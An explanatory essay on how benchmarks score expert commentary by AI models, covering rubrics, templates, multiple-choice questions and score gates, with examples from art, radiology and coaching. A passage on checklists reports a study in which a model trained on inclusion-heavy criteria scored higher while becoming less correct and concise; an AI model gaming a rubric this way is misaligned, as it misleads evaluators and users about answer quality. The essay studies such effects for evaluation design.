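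A yes-or-no question can cover a broad quality. In *AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), two people judged critiques of photographs, paintings and virtual images such as game scenes. For each of 100 cases, they saw five critiques by different models without knowing which model had written which. They answered four yes-or-no questions about each critique: was it grounded in the picture, was it specific, did it use suitable criteria for the image, and was its analysis useful? The score was 1 plus the number of yeses, so it ran from 1 to 5.

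Each of these qualities could have had its own scale. Instead, the evaluators answered yes if a critique was strong compared with the others in its group of five and no if it was weak. A critique could therefore get a no for grounding without having made anything up, because other critiques were better grounded.

Because each score depends on the other commentaries in the batch, scores from different batches can't be compared. The same commentary could look strong on all four qualities and score 5 alongside four bare captions, but look weak on all four and score 1 alongside four curators' essays. Hu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by putting the same five models in every batch, so the models' averages can fairly be compared. Adding a sixth model, or a new version of one of the five, would require judging all the critiques together again.

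They also had Claude Opus 5 score the same critiques:

| Model | Human score | Claude Opus 5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| ArtiMuse | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, fine-tuned on critiques | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ArtQuant | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Both columns run from 1 to 5, but Claude gave an overall rating, while the human score counts yes answers. The matching 2.5s and 2.6s therefore don't show that Claude and the people agree on what a 2.5 means. In both columns, two models score well above the other three.

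Relative judgments are useful when evaluators find it easier to compare critiques than to rate one on its own. They work for comparing models at a single point in time, but they can't show whether models have improved over a year or whether any has reached a curator's standard.

### Do checklists reward length?

A longer commentary has more chances to meet a criterion. In *ResearchRubrics*, report length correlated modestly with score for two of the three systems (about 0.24 to 0.28). This may put experts at a disadvantage. Clinicians in *WHBench* wrote answers averaging 94 words, while typical model answers ran 200 to 500.

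*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that the judges may not be at fault when longer answers score higher. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher with all six judge models, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But writers who gave longer answers had no advantage overall. Three sets of answers averaged about 230 characters and had an average score of 0.875, while three sets averaged about 520 characters and had an average score of 0.868. The judges probably rewarded answers for covering the criteria, and covering more criteria usually, but not always, takes more words.

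This is only partly reassuring for expert commentary. If the criteria list everything that could be said about a painting, a judge who applies them perfectly will still prefer the writer who says everything. Models already tend to cover everything, as their photo critiques showed.

Mahmoud and colleagues show how far the problem can go when developers train a model to score well. They gave a small language model medical and scientific questions and rewarded it for meeting checklist criteria. For the medical run with the stronger judge, they then compared the model's answers from before and after training. Leading models that used the checklist picked the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions, while leading models without it picked the original answers on 78.4%.

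On scales from 1 to 7, judges without the checklist rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The checklists had encouraged this, because 90.2% of their weight was on criteria that rewarded including something and only 8.6% was on criteria that rewarded correctness or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly.

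The study doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a more balanced checklist, and the judges without the checklist were also language models, which may share faults. A checklist puts this pressure on a model only when developers use the benchmark, or one like it, to improve the model rather than just to test it.

### What the list leaves out

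A commentary can meet every criterion without being a good commentary. Suppose the artist painted the plum's bark with a dry brush, and a writer produces this:

> Plum blossom, ink on paper, Yuan dynasty. Dry brush on the bark. Snow on the flowering branch: resilience in winter.

These 20 words score 25/25. They contain useful facts, but a curator would call them notes because they don't explain how the rough bark and the open flowers work together, or why the artist might have painted the branch alone. A rubric author can add a criterion for a particular connection, such as "uses the rough bark to support the reading of resilience", but this only covers connections the author has thought of, and an original critic may make a different one.

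A checklist gives no credit for good remarks that its author did not list. Commentary B describes the arrangement of the branch and flowers more closely than A does, but earns nothing for this. If the author added "describes how the branch and flowers are arranged" for 5 points, B would overtake A, with 10/30 (0.33) against 7/30 (0.23).

One way to find such gaps is to ask people who have never seen the criteria for their opinions. Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) did this in *Modality Maturity Index* for text, images, audio, video and documents that models had produced in answer to everyday requests. A judge model with human-written criteria agreed with people who hadn't read them on 70.8% of 1,499 judgments, but Scott's π, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.41. The researchers attribute the disagreement partly to mistakes by the judge and partly to the difficulty of writing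 criteria for open-ended requests. The people also saw the full response, while the judge assessed one part at a time.

Medical schools have had a similar argument about practical exams, in which examiners watch a trainee treat a patient or an actor. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) argued against checklists in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (an OSCE is an exam of this kind). Later comparisons have been more favorable to checklists. But *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found that its checklist had poor reliability, although people often choose checklists for their objectivity. Across 144 trainees, examiners' ratings of overall performance correlated at 0.19 with checklist scores and at 0.85 with scores on a nine-item competency scale. Some of that 0.85 may reflect a general impression that influenced both ratings, so it doesn't prove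 that the scale was more accurate.

### Can better design solve these problems?

With negative criteria, a model can lose points by saying everything. In the part of HealthBench that *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used to grade Google's AI search summaries, 12,218 of 41,180 criteria, or about 30%, described content to avoid. For the plum painting, an author could subtract points for praise that would fit any picture, such as A calling the brushwork "masterly". But an author can't list every way to be wrong or tedious about a painting, whereas the list of useful facts is fairly short. A catch-all such as "contains a false statement" covers more mistakes, but the judge then has to know the painting as well as the author does.

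Another reply is to control length. Benchmark designers can set a word limit, which makes every writer choose what to include, or adjust the scores afterwards. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, uses an adjustment introduced for HealthBench Professional:

adjusted score = score − *c* × (length in characters − 2,000).

For HealthBench Hard, a difficult version of the benchmark, *c* is 0.0000784, so every extra 1,000 characters lowers the score by about 8 points out of 100. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters and its adjusted score was 25.25, while GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged about 1,700 characters and its adjusted score was 41.21. These figures imply unadjusted scores of about 42 for KMed-31B and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the adjustment reversed their order.

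A correction this strong needs a good justification. The formula penalizes every extra character equally, whether it belongs to a repeated disclaimer or to the most perceptive sentence in the text. It also adds points to anything under 2,000 characters, so an empty answer would get about 16 out of 100. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated its own correction by asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers. It warns that these instructions changed the content as well as the length, and that the adjusted scores don't remove the influence of length. A word limit is simpler and fairer to writers, who know the rule before they begin. But the limit has to suit the task, because 50 words may be enough for advice on a photograph and far too few for a curator's essay.

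Neither remedy helps much with a commentary whose parts don't connect. To assess that, a judge has to read the commentary as a whole. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a method in which the judge considers the entire checklist and gives a single score instead of adding up separate verdicts. This leaves room for judgment but makes it harder to see where a commentary lost points. An author can instead keep the checklist and add a separate holistic score. The 20-word notes would then get 1.00 on the checklist and perhaps 2 out of 5 overall, which would show that the writer had the facts but had not made them into a commentary.

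## What do fixed templates and predefined options gain and lose?

The 20-word notes on the plum painting met every checklist criterion, but a curator would not accept them as a commentary. A *structured template*, a fixed set of sections or fields, calls for similar notes from the start.

Benchmark designers use fixed formats in three ways. They can have the model write under fixed headings, leaving the prose within each section free. They can let the model write freely and then convert its text into fields, many of which have a *predefined option set*, or closed list of permitted answers. Or they can skip the writing and have the model choose the best of several ready-made comments. Tighter formats make scoring easier but leave less of the commentary to score.

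### Writing under fixed headings

The appreciation task in *CArtBench* gives a model a picture of a Chinese artwork and asks for four sections of one to three sentences each, covering background, content, artistic characteristics and overall evaluation. The task covers 86 artworks, and experts wrote the reference appreciations under the same headings. A program can therefore compare the model's comments on technique with the expert's, even if the two would have ordered their topics differently without the template.

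Seven of the ten models produced all four headings every time, and two others did so for at least 97% of the artworks, but the content matched the references much less closely. *CArtBench* measures similarity with a weighted composite of four metrics: BERTScore (45%), ROUGE-L (20%), BLEU (10%) and a version of CIDEr (25%), which counts shared phrases and gives rarer ones more weight. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 0.261, about 37% of the 0.698 that human writers averaged.

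This doesn't mean its appreciations were 37% as good. The human writers had a ROUGE-L of 0.699 against the references, while no model exceeded 0.237. As the photo critics showed, people who write independently about the same picture rarely match each other's wording that closely. The writers may have worked from the same catalog texts as the experts who prepared the references. If so, part of the gap comes from their access to those texts.

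Gemini 2.5 Flash produced all four headings for only 22 of the 86 artworks (26%) and had the lowest composite score, 0.170. The composite has no term for headings, so missing headings didn't lower the score directly, but missing sections could have lowered it by leaving less text to match. The 26% doesn't show how serious the formatting problem was, because a text with one reworded heading fails the check just like a text that stops halfway.

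Another part of *CArtBench* suggests that Gemini had a broader problem. On fixed-answer questions about what an artwork shows, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 82% for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Gemini can probably recognize a vase or a horse, so some of its answers may have been marked wrong because they were incomplete or in the wrong form.

Three experts also rated the appreciations by three models on scales from 1 to 5 and flagged major factual errors:

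| Model | Interpretation grounded in evidence | Cultural and historical fit | Depth of insight | Texts flagged for major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 3.64 | 3.70 | 3.66 | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 3.65 | 3.61 | 3.62 | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.34 | 9.3% |

Gemini came last on all three of these dimensions, by 0.28 to 0.43 points, even though none of them concerns headings. Its appreciations were therefore probably weaker in substance as well as badly labeled. But the experts could see the layout and may have marked down texts that looked unfinished. A cleaner test would score Gemini's texts both as written and with only the missing headings added.

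The experts in *CArtBench* rated only texts by models, so their ratings can be used to rank the three models but not to measure how far any of them falls short of a curator. *CArtBench* still presents the ratings as confirmation that models fall far short of expert writing.

Headings also limit how the writer can organize an argument. A curator might want to argue that the rough, dry brushwork on the plum's bark makes its resilience in winter more convincing. The four headings put the brushwork in one section and the meaning in another, so the curator has to split the argument or repeat it. Headings can also lead to filler. Commentary B has no overall evaluation, but a model given a heading for one will usually write it even if it has nothing to add. The *CArtBench* prompt warns against generic praise for this reason, but the heading check can't detect it. Commentary A, which has the wrong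 dynasty, would pass that check if someone sorted its sentences under the four headings and added a line of praise.

### Turning free text into fields

Writers can use their own words if the text is converted to a fixed template afterwards. *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach to compare a model's chest X-ray report with a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. A language model first identifies which of 13 conditions each report describes as present, then extracts five attributes for each condition that both describe as present.

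| Field | Permitted values | How a program compares the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Positive, negative, unclear | Agreement on positive and negative findings |
| First occurrence | Current, previous, N/A | Exact match |
| Change | Improving, stable, worsening, mixed, N/A | Exact match |
| Severity | Mild, moderate, severe, mixed, N/A | Exact match |
| Location | Free phrases | Similarity |
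| Recommendation | Free phrases | Similarity |

Suppose the radiologist writes, "The moderate right pleural effusion has grown since Monday," and the model writes, "There is a mild pleural effusion on the right." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.) The two reports match on presence and location but differ on severity and on change, which is marked "worsening" for the radiologist's report and "N/A" for the model's. Unlike an overall similarity score, these separate comparisons let a developer see that the model found the fluid but underestimated it and didn't compare it with the earlier image.

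The attribute scores need to be read together with the presence scores, because a model that reports only the most obvious condition, and describes it well, can score well on all five attributes while missing every other condition.

Jiang and colleagues had five radiologists check the method on 100 reports, marking each extracted attribute as correct (1 point), partially correct (half a point) or incorrect (0). With GPT-4o doing the extraction, average scores ranged from 0.78 for severity and first occurrence to 0.94 for recommendations. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, they ranged from 0.40 for recommendations to 0.76 for location. The quality of the conversion therefore depends heavily on the model that does it, and a mistake in extraction looks the same as a mistake in the report.

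The paper also reports high correlations between its automatic scores and the radiologists' ratings, at 0.915 for attributes with a list of values and 0.994 for free phrases compared by a language model. But the first figure comes from only six pairs of averages (three attributes for each of the two models), and the second from only four. The radiologists were judging whether a model had read existing reports correctly. They didn't rank model-written reports, so the study doesn't show that they would prefer a report with a higher *CLEAR* score.

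Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *S-RRG-Bench*, skip the prose and train models to fill in the fields directly from the X-ray. For each disease that is present, the model gives a name, a probability from 1 to 3, a severity and a location. It lists absent diseases by name only. A program built the reference answers by searching radiologists' reports for keywords, and GPT-4 tidied up the locations. The final score is

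score = ½ × (disease score + detail score).

The disease score is high when the model names most of the diseases in the reference and few others. It is calculated separately for present and absent diseases. The detail score averages the severity, location, and probability scores for each disease that both the model and the reference mark as present. The severity score is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the location score is BLEU, and the probability score is 1 minus the squared difference between the two probability values.

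The probability formula can score a wrong answer lower than a blank one, so a model would do better by leaving the field blank when its estimate is uncertain. If the reference gives 3 and the model gives 2, the model earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a blank field. With severity and location correct, its detail score is 0.67. If the model gives 1 instead, the formula as written yields 1 − 4 = −3, and the detail score drops to −0.33.

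Li and colleagues validated this score against ratings from GPT-4 instead of radiologists. The score had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those ratings, compared with 0.54 for BLEU and 0.57 for GREEN. But they had told GPT-4 to judge whether the diseases were right and whether the probability, severity and location were accurate. The score measures the same things, which explains much of the agreement.

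Both methods also depend on a reference report, so they penalize a model for mentioning a finding that the radiologist left out. The 2026 method RadRef avoids this by checking reports against the X-ray itself.

Fields like these were possible because radiologists had already agreed on much of their vocabulary. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), a company technical report, lists earlier standards such as BI-RADS, a set of assessment categories for breast imaging; RadLex, a controlled list of radiology terms; and RadReport, a collection of report templates. Jiang and colleagues took their 13 conditions from an existing X-ray dataset and the idea for their attributes from a 2015 guide to writing reports. Kazemzadeh and Naderi still want to keep the narrative report, because doctors need it to convey nuance and uncertainty.

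Art historians share terms for media and periods, so those fields are easy to define. Interpretation is harder, because a list of permitted meanings for plum blossom, for example, would exclude the new, well-supported readings that the reinterpretation task in *CArtBench* requires.

### A template for the plum painting

Here is a small invented template for the plum painting, with the two commentaries converted into it:

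| Field | Correct answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Ink | Ink | Ink |
| Motif | Plum branch | Plum branch | Plum branch |
| Symbolic reading | Resilience | Resilience | Not stated |
| Period | Yuan | Tang | Not stated |
| **Correct fields** | | **3 of 4** | **2 of 4** |

Two people could fill in this template within a minute and would probably agree on every entry. The template shows exactly where each commentary falls short, and it doesn't reward length, because a second paragraph on the motif adds no points.

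The template also leaves out a great deal. Neither commentary describes a brush technique, so both lost points on the technique scale and on the checklist. The template has no field for technique, so the omission doesn't affect their scores here, and a superb account of the brushwork wouldn't either. Commentary A's remark that the plum blooms when other plants are bare is also left out, because the field records only the meaning, not the reason for it.

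A judge using a broad scale can often take an unexpected remark into account, but a person or program filling in predefined fields has to discard it.

### "Not stated" and "cannot be determined"

The template counts both A's wrong dynasty and B's silence as a field without a correct answer. These are different faults, and some readers would not consider B's silence a fault. Recording "not stated" as a separate value at least lets a benchmark report errors and omissions separately.

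Deciding what counts as "not stated" can be difficult. The X-ray dataset that Jiang and colleagues started from had separate labels for conditions that a report ruled out and conditions that it didn't mention. The radiologists found that the two overlapped, because a phrase like "Lungs are clear" rules out many conditions without naming any. For their own labels, they therefore rated the certainty expressed in the report and separately noted whether the condition was mentioned.

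The final version has only three values: positive, negative and unclear. "Unclear" covers both reports that say the size of the heart cannot be evaluated and reports that give no indication either way. A doctor would want to know which it was, because in the second case the radiologist may not have looked at the heart.

The same distinction applies to art. A critic who writes "the style alone doesn't settle the date" has considered the question, while commentary B ignores it. *CArtBench* tells models to say so when they can't establish something from the image. If a template has no value for "cannot be determined", whoever fills it in has to record that doubt as a missing answer or replace it with a guess.

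"Not stated" can also be wrongly recorded as the reference answer. If a curator's essay on the plum painting doesn't mention the period, a program that converts the essay into fields will record "not stated" as the right answer. Commentary B then matches, and a commentary that correctly says "Yuan" is marked wrong. The same can happen in *CLEAR* when the radiologist's report doesn't give a severity and the model's report does. Authors can avoid this by filling in the correct answers from everything known about the picture, as the plum template does.

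Designers then have to decide how many points to give for "cannot be determined". If it scores as much as a correct answer, a model can get full marks by choosing it every time, but if it scores the same as a wrong answer, the model should always guess. A standard solution is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "cannot be determined", and −1/(*k* − 1) for a wrong answer, where *k* is the number of possible answers. With five possible dynasties, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point. A blind guess then scores 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 on average, the same as "cannot be determined", so a model gains by answering only when it has real knowledge. If this rule applied to the period field, A would score 2.75 and B would stay at 2.

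The multiple-choice part of *CArtBench* calls for an "unable to determine" option in questions that ask for a work's likely period from its style. The best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 56% of these correctly, compared with 81% to 94% for the other question types. The gap could come from choosing the wrong period or from choosing "unable to determine" too often, and a count of how often the model chose that option would show which.

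### From spoken coaching to multiple choice

A coach's comments are harder to put into fields because a tip about a jump shot has almost nothing in common with a tip about a piano piece. For *Ego-Exo4D*, experts watched videos of people practicing physical skills and spoke their comments into a web tool, which stored each comment with its time in the video. The transcripts are long and wandering, and they contain speech recognition errors.

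*EXACT* (Yi, Pan and colleagues, 2025) turned this material into 3,521 multiple-choice questions on 11 activities, from soccer and bouldering to bike repair and violin. Each question shows a video clip, usually under ten seconds long, with five comments, and the task is to pick the one from an expert.

GPT-4o corrected the transcripts, cut them into short comments that make sense on their own, and sorted these into praise and tips for improvement. It then wrote four wrong comments to go with each expert comment. If the expert comment was praise, GPT-4o replaced the action with a plausible alternative or added an action that never happened. If it was a tip, GPT-4o named the wrong mistake, gave a false technical reason, attributed the problem to something irrelevant, or suggested a correction that wouldn't help. For example, if the expert said that misaligned feet had thrown a shot off balance,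 GPT-4o might write that an untucked jersey was the cause.

Yi and colleagues then tried to remove questions that a model could answer without watching the video. They required each wrong comment to be between 80% and 120% of the length of the right one, and no more than eight words longer or shorter. They also gave several language models the five comments without the video, and dropped a question if more than 20% of the models picked the right one. Finally, 16 experts checked the questions against the videos and removed any in which a supposedly wrong comment was also true.

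After this last check, every wrong answer should contain a false claim about the video, so *EXACT* shouldn't penalize models for true remarks, which can happen when commentary is compared with a reference.

Scoring is also simple, although a fifth of the questions can be answered by luck. The last column corrects for this with the formula (accuracy − 20) ÷ 80, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100%:

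| | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, the best model tested | 44.7% | 31% |
| People without expertise | 61.9% | 52% |
| Experts | 82.0% | 78% |

The experts still missed almost one question in five. Some of the short clips may not show enough to answer the question, or some of the wrong comments may be more defensible than the review suggested.

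### High scores without the video

The models in that table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do far better. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 115 video benchmarks, including *EXACT*, for shortcuts. On a sample of about 300 *EXACT* questions, it recorded 81.3% accuracy without any video, about the same as the experts achieved after watching the clips.

Seeing the video added little to accuracy. Song and colleagues give two figures for accuracy with 32 frames, 69.2% and 83.7%, and the higher is only 2.4 points above the result without video. They also compared one model's answers to 289 questions with and without the frames. The model got 42 right only with the video and 26 only without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069).

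The clues must be in the five comments, because the question only asks which comment fits the video. Anyone who knows basketball can reject the comment about the untucked jersey without watching the shot. The wrong comments may also have a recognizable style, since GPT-4o invented them, while the right ones are based on what a coach said. Or the newer models may have been trained on the material. A search found no exact text matches for *EXACT*, but that doesn't rule out this possibility.

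The language models that Yi and colleagues used as a filter missed too many of the clues, whatever those clues are. Such a filter removes only the questions that its own models can solve. *EgoExoMem* (2026), a benchmark partly based on *Ego-Exo4D* videos, has the same weakness. Its designers removed questions until GPT-4o, given only the text, scored below 45% on every question type. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so some clues remained even for GPT-4o, and a stronger model may find more. Designers have to repeat the check as models improve.

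In 35 of the 115 benchmarks, models or simple programs came within five points of a strong model's accuracy without seeing any of the video. This happened in 19% of benchmarks released through 2024 and 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that one reason may be designers' growing use of language models to write questions.

If a model scores high without the video, its *EXACT* score doesn't show whether it can judge a performance, though it may still be able to.

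### Recognizing a good comment and writing one

A multiple-choice question tests only part of a coach's work, even if nobody could answer it without watching the video. The right option already contains the observation, the explanation and often the advice, so the model doesn't have to notice the misaligned feet unprompted or decide that they matter more than the grip and the timing. It also doesn't have to find words that help the player or decide when it has said enough. And it can reach the right answer by ruling out the other four.

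The people without expertise chose the right comment 62% of the time, three times the rate expected from guessing, but they probably couldn't have produced most of those comments themselves.

Designers still have good reason to use fixed answers, because automatic scores for written feedback can be nearly useless. *X-AQA* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on videos of sports, fitness exercises, rehabilitation and other skills such as surgery. In some tasks the models had to choose a category, such as whether an exercise was correct, and in others they had to write feedback.

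| Model | Categories (kappa) | Written feedback (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.249 | 0.862 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.213 | 0.867 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.042 | 0.865 |

These figures are for the datasets that Ding and colleagues also used to train their own model. Molmo2-8B, a small model, was barely better than chance at choosing a category, while GPT-6.1 Sol was clearly better. Yet their written feedback received almost the same BERTScore. It is much more likely that BERTScore missed a difference in quality than that a model that can hardly tell a good exercise from a bad one gives equally good advice.

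Category scores also need a chance baseline, which isn't always obvious. On four datasets that Ding and colleagues kept out of training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a macro F1 of 0.332 on categories, while random guessing scored 0.483. The model's kappa was about 0, so it probably gave nearly the same answer every time. Without the baseline, a reader might take 0.332 as a sign of slight ability.

A benchmark could use both formats on the same video. The model would write its own comment before seeing the options, so that it couldn't borrow from them. If it wrote "work on your balance" but then chose the right comment, the designers would know that it can recognize good advice that it didn't give.

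### Prompts that reveal the dimensions

A fixed format also shows the writer what will be scored. The *CArtBench* prompt specifies material, technique, color and line under artistic characteristics, so a model that would never have mentioned technique will do so. The plum template would have a similar effect if commentary B's writer had to fill it in, because an empty field labeled "period" would lead the writer to add a date.

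Ding and colleagues trained and tested one version of their model with the assessment criteria in the prompt and another without them. On the datasets kept out of training, macro F1 for categories was 0.557 with the criteria and 0.470 without. Adding the criteria to the prompt of the starting model, which had no such training, raised its score only from 0.523 to 0.531, well within the margin of error. The benefit therefore seems to depend on learning to use the criteria. It didn't extend to written feedback, where the trained model's BERTScore on the same datasets was slightly lower with the criteria (0.871) than without (0.874).

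Revealing the dimensions is fair for some kinds of commentary. Radiologists know that the doctor who ordered the X-ray wants the location and severity of a finding, so the prompt should give a model the same information. But in art criticism, deciding what to discuss is part of the skill. To measure that decision, a designer can compare the model's responses to two prompts, one that names the fields and one that asks only for a commentary. If the writer of commentary B gives the correct dynasty when a form asks for it, the writer knew the date and either forgot to include it or didn't think it worth mentioning.

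## How are sub-scores combined into one result?

Each commentary receives several scores, such as levels on five dimensions or verdicts on a dozen criteria. Anyone who wants to rank models has to combine these into one result, and the rule they choose determines how much a high score can make up for a low one.

### Adding up, or passing every part

A *compensatory* rule, such as a mean or weighted sum, lets strengths offset weaknesses. An essay on the plum painting that earned level 5 on four dimensions but level 1 on historical accuracy, for naming the wrong dynasty, would still average 4.2. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the score a text keeps if it fails one essential criterion and meets all the others. On the plum checklist, a text that omits only the period keeps 18 of 25 points, or 72%.

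A *conjunctive* rule requires a text to meet each of several conditions separately. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) describes a medical course at Heidelberg University in which students had to pass two written exams and a practical one. A high mark in one exam couldn't make up for a fail in another. A gate works the same way, since a commentary that fails it gets no credit for its other qualities.

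Conjunctive rules can be lenient or strict. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 trainee surgeons worked through eight test stations. Nine passed on total score alone, and the number stayed at nine when trainees also had to pass at least half of the stations. Only one trainee passed all eight, so a rule that required every station would have failed the other twelve.

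Another strict option is to rank models by their weakest result. *Position* (2026) tried this on a public leaderboard of 22 models and five tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth by mean score but twelfth by weakest result, which was 0.28 on a mathematics test.

### A gate before the ratings

*CArtBench* starts the scoring of its reinterpretation task with a pass/fail check for plausibility. Art specialists chose 25 canonical Chinese works with standard interpretations, and four models had to go beyond those interpretations while staying faithful to the picture. Three raters, two art graduate students and a professor, applied the check. A text failed if it clearly misread the subject, gave a clearly wrong period or type of work, contradicted accepted art history, or invented substantial facts without admitting uncertainty.

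The raters then scored the texts they had passed from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. The three primary ones are novelty, coherence and use of evidence, and the other two are elaboration and insight. The last column below is a rough calculation that gives every failed text a 1:

| Model | Passed the gate | Primary dimensions, passed texts only | Primary dimensions, failures counted as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
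| Qwen3-VL-235B | 88.0% | 3.75 | 3.42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.7% | 3.57 | 3.22 |
| GLM-4.6V | 85.3% | 3.65 | 3.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.7% | 3.67 | 2.89 |

*CArtBench* concludes that the models differ mainly in how often they make a disqualifying error, much less in the quality of the texts that pass. But three models have pass rates within three percentage points of each other, so nearly all of the difference in pass rates comes from Gemini. The evidence for that difference is modest, since the 95% intervals for Gemini (60% to 81%) and Qwen (79% to 96%) overlap slightly.

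The reasons for failure are also too unclear to help a developer much. The raters failed texts 52 times, including 10 times for a wrong period, 6 times for misread or missed content, and 31 times for "other" reasons.

### Who is left after the gate?

Scores given after a gate cover only the texts that passed it, so a model that passed once and got the top score for that text would have a perfect average. Gemini's average of 3.67 comes from 53 judgments and Qwen's 3.75 from 66, and the two sets may cover different paintings. If Gemini failed the gate on the hardest works, its average leaves out its worst writing.

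The average also depends on how strict the raters are, because each rater applied the gate separately. When a strict rater failed a text and two lenient ones passed it, only the lenient raters scored it.

Counting failures as 1 moves Gemini from second place to last. The choice of 1 is arbitrary, but counting failures as 0 gives the same order.

The same problem can reverse the top of a ranking. Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, tested models on 223 written professional tasks, such as assessing a takeover offer. Each task has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" and five "ideal". Failing any mandatory criterion gives a score of 0. Otherwise,

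score = 0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met).

On the tasks they passed, GPT-5.4 averaged 84.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82.6%. But Claude passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 only 47, so Claude led by 22.6% to 17.7% when failed tasks were counted as zero. The overlap Maloo reports between the top two models implies that they passed only 26 of the same tasks.

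Models' scores on passed tasks are close, and Maloo argues from this that models do about equally good work once they recognize what kind of problem they face. The formula explains some of this closeness, since every passed task earns at least 0.40. Selection may explain more, because each model's average covers only the tasks it understood.

Scoring every text on every dimension and applying the gate afterwards is better than comparing models only on items that all of them passed, since those items may be few and easy. *KWBench* collects verdicts on all 15 criteria, so Maloo can report that failed answers still met about half of the non-mandatory ones. In *CArtBench*, by contrast, the novelty and coherence of the failed interpretations are unknown.

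### Critical facts and fine details

*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to score descriptions of 1,038 detailed images, including photographs, documents, charts and artworks. Each image has about four "Must-Right" criteria and six "Easy-Wrong" ones. Must-Right criteria cover the main facts in general terms. For a photograph of a vegetable display, for example, the description has to mention vegetables and shelves. Easy-Wrong criteria cover details that models had missed or misread, such as the number of shelves.

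The scoring rule is

score = *G* × (Easy-Wrong criteria met ÷ all Easy-Wrong criteria),

where *G* is 1 if the description meets every Must-Right criterion and 0 if it misses any. Suppose an image has four Must-Right and six Easy-Wrong criteria. A description that meets all four and three of the six scores 0.50. One that meets three of the four and all six scores 0, although it meets nine criteria in total and the first description only seven. Failed descriptions stay in a model's average as zeros, so every model's score covers all the images.

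The gate changes the gaps between models and sometimes their order. The second column here combines the published accuracies for the two kinds of criteria, weighted by how many there are of each:

| Model | All criteria met | Passed the gate | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 88.8% | 82.9% | 70.1% |
| Seed-1.8 | 79.5% | 73.6% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.4% | 78.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.7% | 26.2% | 8.4% |

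The gap between the first and last models grows from 45 points to 62. GPT-5.5 also overtakes Seed-1.8 because it misses more details but fewer main facts.

Much of the wider gap comes from multiplying the chances of meeting each criterion. Seed-2.0-Lite meets 95.6% of individual Must-Right criteria and Qwen2.5-VL-7B meets 65.0%. If errors were independent, the chance of meeting four criteria in a row would be about 83% for the first model and 18% for the second. A gated ranking therefore spreads models out even when their descriptions are the same, so a wider spread doesn't prove that the measure is better.

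Wei and colleagues also compared their ranking of five models with one based on people's votes, and the two matched exactly. But ranking the models by the simple share of criteria met gives the same order, so the match isn't evidence that the gate helped.

### Commentaries A and B under five rules

The gate in *PerceptionRubrics* differs from the one in *CArtBench* in a way that matters for expert commentary. It fails a text for leaving something out, whereas *CArtBench* fails texts only for what they get wrong. The two plum commentaries show the difference:

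| Rule | A | B | Result | A suitable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the five levels | 3.0 | 3.0 | Tie | Comparing drafts that an editor will correct |
| Weighted checklist | 0.28 | 0.20 | A leads | Checking for content that an expert has specified |
| Lowest of the five levels | 1 | 2 | B leads | Finding writers with no serious weakness |
| Gate against a wrong date | Fail | Pass | Only B passes | Publishing text without another check |
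| Gate requiring the right date | Fail | Fail | Neither passes | Writing catalog entries, which need a date |

Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, suggest asking whether it is worse to pass a student who deserves to fail or to fail one who deserves to pass. If a museum releases an audio guide without anyone reading the text first, passing A is worse, because visitors will believe the wrong dynasty. Rejecting A is worse for a curator who checks every date anyway, since correcting one word would make A more useful than B.

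A gate makes most sense when one fault ruins everything else. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives a score of 0 to instructions for a cutting machine if the tool would collide with something, even if the finished shape is accurate. In art commentary, a single error usually does less damage. Commentary A's link between the snow and the plum's resilience still holds despite the dating error, though an explanation of the snow as a comment on the Tang court would not. A rubric could therefore limit the gate to errors on which the interpretation depends.

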